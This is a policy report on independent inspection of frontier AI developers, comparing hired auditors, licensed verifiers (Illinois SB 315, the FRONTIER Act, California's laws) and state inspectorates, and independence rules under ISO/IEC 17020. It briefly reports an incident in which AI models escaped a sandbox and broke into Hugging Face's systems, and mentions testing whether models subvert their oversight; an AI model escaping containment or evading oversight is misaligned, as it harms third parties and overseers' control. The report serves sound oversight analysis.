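# Independent inspectorates for frontier AI developers: qualified inspectors, reports, rights of reply and enforcement

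## What an inspectorate is and what it would inspect at a frontier AI developer

An inspectorate is a permanent body, with its own staff and with powers and duties set by law, that examines organisations from outside and reports what it finds. Most countries have several. Inspectors examine nuclear power stations, banks' loan files, schools, prisons and slaughterhouses. Accounting firms and non-profit research groups do similar work without a statute giving them such powers and duties, so this report uses the wider term "inspecting body" for any organisation, public or private, that examines a company from outside and reports its findings.

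Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. US laws of 2025 and 2026 set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as those from biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer follows its framework, and often the company's board cannot either.

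### Inspection, audit, evaluation, certification, supervision

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that terms such as auditing, evaluation and assurance risk losing their meaning because so many writers treat them as interchangeable. Older industries have a settled vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain. Most of the definitions below follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020).

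An inspection is an examination of something to determine whether it meets detailed requirements or, in the inspector's professional judgment, general ones. For example, a hygiene officer inspects a restaurant's cold store to decide whether it is clean enough. An audit gathers information and assesses it objectively against requirements set beforehand, as when an accountant compares a company's books with the accounting rules. The difference is small, and writers on AI mostly call both "audits".

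A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model forty hacking exercises and count how many it solves. Nobody can judge whether that count is acceptable until someone has decided what number is too high, so evaluations alone, however many there are, do not make an audit.

Certification is an outside body's statement that a company or product has met stated requirements. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information-security standard. That certificate provides no information about biological weapons. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an inspecting body is competent to perform stated tasks.

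Supervision is a public authority's continuing watch over a company, with the power to give it orders. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks, and inspection is one of its tools. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the ECB's inspection teams enter a bank with a scope and timetable set in advance, work from a lockable office and get read-only access to the bank's systems.

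### Following the framework and having a good one

A developer might promise in its safety framework that, before any public release, staff will test the model for its ability to help with biological weapons and a senior manager will sign the results. It could keep both promises every time and have dated records to prove it. But the same model could already have spent four months inside the company writing code and running experiments, with wide permissions and hardly anyone watching, because the framework doesn't cover internal use.

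This developer would pass a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer did what its safety framework says, but fail an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework, if followed, limits the risk enough. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, though they also count how a company carries out its framework as part of adequacy. They prefer the word "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary policy and "audit" for checks against legal duties. Here, "compliance audit" covers both.

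The weak framework in the example is invented, but the worry is real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain, their scope varies a good deal, and they typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. A developer with such a clause could in principle relax its precautions because a rival had done so, and still pass a compliance audit.

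Compliance is nonetheless the easier place to start, because an auditor can check what a developer does against its written commitments. Someone assessing adequacy must first decide how much risk is too much, and there is no agreed answer. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) provides for a yearly independent audit of compliance. But a developer that expects outsiders to hold it to its commitments has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, and an inspectorate that could examine only compliance would have no way to object to that.

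### From appointment to sanction

An inspection has to pass through a chain of steps before it can reliably change what a company does:

1. Appointment: someone chooses the inspecting body, sets its task and arranges its pay.
2. Access: the company opens its systems, records and staff to the inspectors.
3. Evidence: the inspectors test, read and interview.
4. Finding: they reach a reasoned conclusion that a practice meets or falls short of a stated requirement.
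5. Report: they set out the findings for people who can use them, sometimes after redaction, the removal of sensitive passages.
6. Reply: the company answers the findings, before or after they take effect or appear in public. Its entitlement to do so is the right of reply.
7. Correction: the company makes the changes, or corrective actions, that the inspecting body has recommended or ordered.
8. Sanction: someone with the power to do so penalises a company that refuses.

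During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

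Here the chain was weak at access. On any question that depended on the missing data, the investigators could make no finding, so there was nothing to publish and nothing for OpenAI to answer or repair. They could still say something useful on other questions. Even with perfect access, the other steps could have failed. A friendly investigator chosen by OpenAI might not have used the access. If the investigators had no right to publish, Hugging Face would have learned only what OpenAI chose to tell it. If OpenAI had no chance to check the report, it might have contained one bad factual error that the company could have used to dismiss the rest. And if nobody had to act on the findings, the hole in the sandbox could have stayed open even after an accurate, public and undisputed report.

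### What there is to inspect

An inspection should begin with the developer's own model tests, because release decisions rely on them. Inspectors would check that staff ran the tests, that the tests measure the danger in question, and that the results support management's conclusions.

Inspectors would also examine the safeguards: training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters (called classifiers) that block what the training misses, and monitoring of how customers use the product. A good result soon goes out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that classifiers let a measurable share of harmful material through and that attackers keep finding new ways round them. Developers also change the system after inspectors have tested it, for example by relaxing a filter for some users. *Frontier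 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem configuration drift.

Security includes protecting the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. A thief with a copy can run the model without any of the developer's filters. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that defends its public product well but has much weaker defences around the machines on which it trains and stores its models. An inspector who looked only at the product would wrongly conclude that the company was secure. Brundage and colleagues also say that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

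Inspectors would also examine how the company uses models internally, where they write code, run experiments and monitor other models. They would check what these models are allowed to access, whether the monitoring covers what they do, and whether anyone acts on the alarms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contains the strongest evidence for inspecting internal use: testers who saw only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator with an interest in deeper access, but the point about timing holds regardless.

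Finally, inspectors would examine managers' decisions. They would ask who can approve or stop a release, and what happened the last time a safety team objected. They would find the evidence in release checklists, records of concerns that staff raised with management, and interviews. Brundage and colleagues would also have inspectors account for the company's computing hardware, because they could otherwise miss a large, unannounced training run.

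Gomez and colleagues sort what an auditor could examine into three levels (model, system and governance) and compare what it takes to audit each. Model-level audits need the scarcest specialists, interfere most with releases and produce the results that go out of date fastest. Governance changes slowly and can be audited with established methods. These are reasoned estimates for a company's internal auditors, not measurements. They suggest that governance is easier to audit than models, yet Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance had reached company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. This is probably partly a matter of convenience, since a developer can let outsiders test a model without letting them into its offices.

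### How outside checking has worked so far

Until 2026, an outside check usually meant that a developer let an evaluator test a nearly finished model shortly before release through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. Most evaluators had even less access at the end of 2025, only that of an ordinary user, according to the survey by Brundage and colleagues. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and the developers' published accounts sometimes did not name them. Companies frequently changed their systems after the tests without having them retested. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them.

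*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three functions for outside assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test on which a model came out just below a danger threshold, or by asking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or merely a knowledge of microbiology. Robustness means trying to reach the same conclusion by different methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. In each case, outside assessors complement the internal safety process rather than replace it, and the developer decides when to bring them in and how deep the assessment goes. The paper leaves out regulatory compliance and broader auditing, so its three functions concern evidence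 and findings and have little to do with correcting problems or imposing sanctions.

During 2026 the evaluators worked more closely with developers. METR, a non-profit, published a review of part of Anthropic's own risk report (METR, 2026), and four developers volunteered for the exercise reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment, an arrangement in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in its offices.

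The Hugging Face incident sped up work on oversight. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. At the end of that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two sets of arrangements followed.

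Six METR employees at Anthropic received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company set up the scheme because it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see it and publish reasoned conclusions.

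OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research sends six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. METR runs two assessments, and Goodfire works mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

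Several safety researchers thought this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that the partners are credible and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but that the scheme does not meet Altman's pledge.

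The older and broader complaint is that AI companies evaluate their own work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits. He said that nobody compels the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

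Outsiders now do some of the grading, so the complaint needs restating in terms of their independence. Bogen measures independence by who controls which systems are examined, what questions the assessors may ask, and whether the findings are made public. The ISO/IEC vocabulary is stricter. If an external body acts for a company and under its control, its work counts as first-party, as if the company had done it alone. By these measures, METR's position at Anthropic is much more independent than SecureBio's, although Anthropic chose both.

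An outside inspector is not necessarily independent. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite their collapses as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* raises a similar doubt about the consultancy Accenture, which is paid to evaluate Anthropic and is also its business partner.

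The accord changes less of this than its title might suggest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* makes clear that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A committee of each company's own board must see that problems get fixed.

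## Who would do the inspecting: government bodies, licensed private verifiers and hired auditors

The September accord leaves developers in control of inspection. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US states want to take some decisions away from the companies, but they disagree about who should decide instead.

### Four models

Most of the disagreement is about who appoints the inspecting body, who sets the standard it applies, and who can punish a company that fails to meet that standard.

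| Model | Who appoints | Who sets the standard | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectorate | The state, which employs the inspectors | The law and the inspectorate | The inspectorate, or a court at its request |
| Licensed private verifier | The company, from among the bodies that hold a government licence | The government sets the goal, and the verifier proposes how to measure it | The government |
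| Auditor hired under a legal duty | The company | Mostly the company, through its own safety framework | The government |
| Industry self-policing | The company | The company or its trade body | The company's own board |

A hired auditor would report full compliance for the invented developer described earlier, whose safety framework did not cover internal use. A licensed verifier could call the missing oversight a deficiency and recommend a remedy, but only the government could force the company to adopt it. An inspectorate with a bank supervisor's powers could order the remedy itself. Under self-policing, the gap would be found only if the company had asked someone to examine its internal use.

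Licensing determines who may carry out inspections, but the company still chooses which licensed verifier to hire. In that respect, a licensed verifier is closer to a hired auditor than to a government inspector.

### Illinois: a hired auditor

Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

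The Illinois law covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first crosses the revenue threshold, whichever is later. The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework also starts in 2028. Auditors who begin that January will therefore have little compliance with that law to examine, and they can hardly audit a full year of it before 2029.

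The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The Act lists the topics that a safety framework must address, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The auditor therefore checks compliance with a standard that the developer has mostly written.

The state's own role is small. Its emergency management agency registers developers, collects their fees and receives a redacted copy of each audit report. The state attorney general also gets a copy and is the only official who can take a developer to court under the Act.

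Illinois thus gets yearly audits without having to build a regulator, but it depends heavily on the auditor's judgment. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although the field has yet to agree on any for embedded assessments. Unlike an accountant who departs from the accounting rules, an AI auditor who runs too few tests mostly can't, for now, be shown a rule they have broken.

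### The FRONTIER Act: an auditor and a verifier

The most elaborate American scheme is still only a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they published a broader, 269-page discussion draft that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, as Hendrix describes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The July bill covers only frontier AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to it with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

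The bill puts heavier duties on bigger companies. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it releases. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the preceding three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outsider every year to audit whether it did. A "very large" developer is one that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private inspector licensed by the government, so it would have both a compliance auditor and an IVO.

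Because Illinois counts only revenue, the two schemes would cover different companies. A laboratory that spent $2 billion in three years and earned $100 million would have to undergo a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

The IVO's adequacy assessment judges whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The bill expressly includes risks from models that the company uses only internally. The IVO must report at least every six months. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

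That definition leaves much to the verifier's judgment. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model carries a one in 2,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, an expected loss of five lives a year. One thinks the model will speed up drug research enough to save fifty lives a year, and the other expects it to save two. If they weighed only lives, the first would pass the model and the second would fail it, though they agree on every test result. Since the developer picks its IVO, it could choose the one that expects larger benefits.

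Government staff would do none of the inspecting under the bill. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the IVOs and receive incident reports, and could demand an extra assessment at any time. Enforcement would fall to other officials. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue for penalties, and only the Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model.

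The duty to retain an IVO begins no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, so if nobody qualifies for a licence, the biggest developers never have to hire one. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If better methods allow a developer to train a dangerous model for $300 million, and it spends no more than that, it will not have to be audited until Congress amends the law.

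Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants would fall outside both. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, made a similar point about industry's proposals in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

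#### Where the bill stands

The House sent H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and has not passed it. The dispute holding it up is more about whether federal law should override state law, known as preemption, than about audits. The July text would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 among the clause's targets. That version of the bill could have ended the only compulsory state audits before any took place.

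On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

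The present bill will soon lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January. Trahan's version has a better chance in the next Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. It would still need the signature of a president whose administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers.

### California: rules for the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

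From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the Government Operations Agency before they offer or conduct an audit in California of the controls a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, in which auditors that can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks may apply to the same agency for designation as IVOs. Neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business in the state, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

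Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework", in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws make it more likely that outside auditors will be competent and independent, but a company may still choose not to be audited. SB 813 offers only a modest inducement. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers do not yet know how much weight courts will give that. A company might also worry that an audit that found serious faults would help the plaintiff.

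Newsom evidently thought the two laws were not enough. On 18 September he signed an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year, and the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether California should place IVOs inside frontier developers' offices, have them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and require a "kill switch" that the government has checked. If California made such an arrangement compulsory, SB 813 would change from a credential for auditors into something close to the federal IVO scheme.

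Connecticut and Virginia have moved more tentatively, with a pilot of independent verification in the one and a study of it in the other.

### Government reviewers

The European Union has the nearest thing to a state inspectorate for frontier models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. The Act's heavier duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so they cover more companies.

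The AI Office decides when to evaluate and whom to send, whereas in Illinois and California, and under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses its own examiners. But the AI Office's power centres on the model, so it is much narrower than that of a bank supervisor, who routinely works on site and interviews staff.

In the United States, government review of models before release is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make the review mandatory. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and the House has referred it to committees.

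Their bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

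The bill would have the NSA check a model just before release. This would give the government far more power over the release than anything in Illinois does, but the bill requires nothing from the NSA while a company is only using a model internally. Such a review would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The deadline also means that an overworked NSA would approve models by default.

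### The case for licensed private verifiers

The idea behind the IVO, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls a regulatory market, is older than any of these bills. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of them. The government oversees these regulators and revokes the licence of any whose clients fail to reach the outcome.

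Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and lobbies for it, made this case for the FRONTIER Act. Its argument rests on three premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

The state lacks the expertise to inspect frontier models. Few people can examine one in depth, and developers pay them far more than any ministry could. A private verifier can offer higher salaries than the civil service and hire more quickly.

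A licensing scheme still requires the government to have experts of its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding every element of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods, so someone in the Commerce Department has to be able to tell a good test for biological-weapons ability from a bad one. Judging a handful of plans takes fewer people than inspecting every developer, so a shortage of government expertise does favour licensing to a degree. It favours licensing less where the relevant knowledge is secret. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviewers. That seems right for parts of nuclear weapons and cyberwarfare, where an evaluator without clearance may not know what a dangerous answer looks like. The government is also less short of expertise than this argument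 assumes, given what the British and American government institutes have already caught before release.

**Fixed rules go out of date quickly.** Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". If a statute prescribed forty hacking exercises in 2026, they might be useless by 2027 because every model could solve them. The FRONTIER Act therefore prescribes no tests. A licence applicant proposes its own and must explain how it will keep them up to date.

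This is a good reason not to write test methods into a statute, but it is not a reason to let private verifiers choose them, because a government inspector with discretion could change them just as easily. Bank supervisors, for example, do not wait for new legislation each time a bank invents a product. The private scheme also has fixed parts, including the spending thresholds that the Under Secretary cannot lower. Preemption can also stop states from updating their laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year bar on state AI laws by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

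**Competition between verifiers improves inspection methods.** One verifier might specialise in attacking safeguards and another in reading a model's internal workings. If the second approach finds more problems, others will copy it, without anyone having had to predict which would work better. A single inspectorate that settled on the wrong method might keep it for years.

However, competition improves whatever the customer pays for, and here the customer is the company under inspection, which may want a thorough examination or a quick and painless one. (The next section discusses how to pay verifiers so that leniency does not win them business.) Licensing is supposed to discourage leniency, because a verifier whose clients fail can lose its licence. But catastrophes are too rare to be a good measure of a verifier's quality. Suppose a careful verifier and a sloppy one have three clients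 each, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent for each of the careful verifier's clients and 2 percent for each of the sloppy one's. The chance that none of the six clients has a catastrophe in five years is 0.99^15 × 0.98^15, or about 64 percent. In that case both verifiers would have spotless records, and the government could not tell from them which one had let its clients run double the risk.

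The FRONTIER Act offers a partial answer. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, so the government could compare two IVOs' findings on the same model. That would yield evidence every year instead of once in a decade. It works only if somebody can tell which of two conflicting assessments is better, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

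The market might also be too small to be competitive. Very few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, and an IVO that lost one of them as a client could lose a third of its income. CDT has warned of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and of "regulatory moats", rules that only incumbents can afford to follow. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with that worry, but a company that simply wanted one federal regime instead of several state ones would be just as likely to support it. The bill's size thresholds reduce the risk of regulatory moats, since a start-up would not need an IVO assessment.

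Private verifiers can recommend changes but cannot order them, which their proponents concede is a further weakness. Fathom, which supports private verification, wants the bill to give the government more ways to make a company close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab and is one of the more sceptical observers of private verification, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Both agree that somebody with public authority has to back the verifier.

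### The case for a state inspectorate

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that public officials should examine developers directly, as bank supervisors examine banks. The legislature would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more information where something worried them, read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level. They would have discretion over how to act on what they learned. At first they might only pass on good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

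Wills argues that because nobody knows yet which rules would make frontier AI safe, a government should first put itself in a position to find out. Supervisors inside a company would learn of a jump in capability before the public did and would see how the company uses its own models. An IVO could learn much the same, since the FRONTIER Act entitles it to unredacted records and access to systems and staff. But supervisors could also compare developers. A supervisor who has seen all of them could notice that four monitor their internal models around the clock and the fifth does not, a comparison that a verifier with one client could not make. Wills lists the concentration of secrets among his proposal's drawbacks, since anyone who broke into the inspectorate's computers could find several developers' most valuable research in one place.

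He also values discretion because it lets officials respond in proportion to the problem. They can raise a minor concern in a phone call and keep formal orders for grave ones. Companies that are frank can expect lighter treatment, which gives them a reason to volunteer bad news. A hired auditor has no comparable reward to offer, and an attorney general who can only sue has few gentle options. But discretion can also lead to favouritism or arbitrary decisions. If an official may delay a release based on a judgment, the company cannot always know beforehand what will satisfy that official, and an official who dislikes the company could use that power to hurt it. Written reasons and a right to appeal reduce the danger but slow the process somewhat.

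Governments have supervised banks, airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers for decades, even though the companies knew more than the officials did. Wills takes this as evidence that supervision can work despite a gap in expertise. The record is mixed, however. Bank supervisors had wide powers and constant access before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Aviation and nuclear regulators can also rely on numerical risk limits, which AI safety frameworks typically lack. The comparison supports the claim that a state can learn to supervise a difficult industry, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a state can learn, which matters because frontier developers release new models every few months.

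The most basic reason for a public body is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. When a developer releases a model that might help someone build a weapon, most of the people at risk are not its customers or shareholders. Wills wants the public interest represented in that decision, and a private verifier, however honest, has no mandate to say how much risk the public should accept. The FRONTIER Act still gives private verifiers much of that decision by asking them to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. A workable alternative is for the government to set the acceptable level of risk and for specialists to do the measuring, which is closer to Hadfield's original idea than the bill is.

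Supervisors may still come to see things as the industry does, particularly when a developer can offer them several times their salary. Wills acknowledges this risk, and also that the body's remit could expand until it neglects the gravest dangers. Political pressure is a separate threat, and a recent Commerce Department case may be an example. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events does not prove that it failed to.

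It does suggest caution about where to put an inspectorate. A body that can delay a release worth billions of dollars will attract more lobbying than a smuggling inquiry, and it would need some protection from the minister above it, such as a fixed term for its head. Licensing private verifiers does not avoid the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who grants and revokes their licences would sit in the same Commerce Department. The Secretary would appoint that official, without a fixed term.

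## Independence from the company inspected

An inspecting body is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings can reward or punish it for them. The inspected company has the most obvious stake, but its rivals have one too, and so may a government that wants the industry to grow. Independence has several parts, and a body can have some of them without the others:

- Appointment: whoever chooses the inspecting body can choose one with a reputation for leniency.
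- Payment: an inspector whose fee falls when the findings are bad has a reason to find less. Even a flat fee gives the client a hold if it makes up much of the body's income.
- Dismissal: a client that can end the contract, or simply let it lapse, can punish a harsh report afterwards.
- Personal financial interest: an inspector or a close relative may own shares whose value depends on the findings.
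- Career prospects: an inspector may hope for a job at the company next year, or may have left one there last year.
- Freedom from ministers: a minister may be able to stop an inspection, hold back a report or remove the head of the body after an unwelcome finding.

A tax-funded inspectorate takes no money from the companies it inspects, but its staff may want to work for them, and a minister may be able to dismiss its head at will. By contrast, METR answers to no minister and Anthropic cannot veto its findings, but Anthropic chose METR and need not invite it back.

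Impartiality means weighing the evidence without favouring anyone. A fully independent inspector may still dislike AI companies, and one who depends on a single company for most of her income may be scrupulously fair. Lawmakers write rules about independence largely because regulators can check whether people follow them. A regulator can find out who owns shares in a developer much more easily than whether an inspector read the evidence fairly.

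### What the international standard counts as independent

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, sorted them into three types. Type A bodies were third parties. Type B bodies were in-house departments that inspected only for their parent organisation, which designed, made or used the things they inspected. Type C bodies also belonged to such an organisation, but they could work for outsiders and did not have to be separate departments, according to a checklist from the accreditation body PJLA.

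In March 2026 ISO (2026) published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 with only two types of inspection body, A and non-A. Bodies accredited under the old edition have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so the old type letters will stay in use for a while. The new edition requires every inspection body to be impartial and grades them only on independence, as the vehicle-inspection association CITA explains in *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026).

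*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditation authority NATA, sets out the new requirements. A type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or "similar competitive items". The body may not belong to a company that does any of this. It may share owners or board members with such a company only if those people have no influence over the outcome of an inspection. A non-A body must keep inspection separate from its other work, and the person who built or maintains an item normally may not inspect it.

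A developer's own safety-testing team would be non-A. A non-profit that only tests models could be type A, but a consultancy that installs a developer's models for its customers could not, at least for those models. Read literally, the word "use" would disqualify any evaluator whose staff use a chatbot to sort through evidence, which by now is probably nearly all of them. An accreditation scheme for AI would need an exception for ordinary office use.

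According to ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), which is guidance on the previous edition, a body must fully meet the core requirements to qualify as type A. It cannot keep a forbidden activity and promise to manage the risk.

The standard is much less strict about fees. It forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, and it makes the body responsible for resisting commercial pressure. But a body can accept an ordinary fee from the company it inspects and keep its type A status. A company can therefore choose a type A body, pay it and replace it the following year.

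### Why payment might corrupt findings

Critics of that arrangement argue roughly as follows:

1. The inspected company decides who gets the next contract.
2. It prefers a favourable report to an accurate one.
3. The inspecting body can shade its findings with little chance that anyone will notice.
4. What the body stands to lose if someone does notice, multiplied by the chance of that, is less than the contract is worth.

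If all four are true, an inspecting body that cares about money will soften its findings. Competition makes this worse, because companies will move their business from honest bodies to lenient ones.

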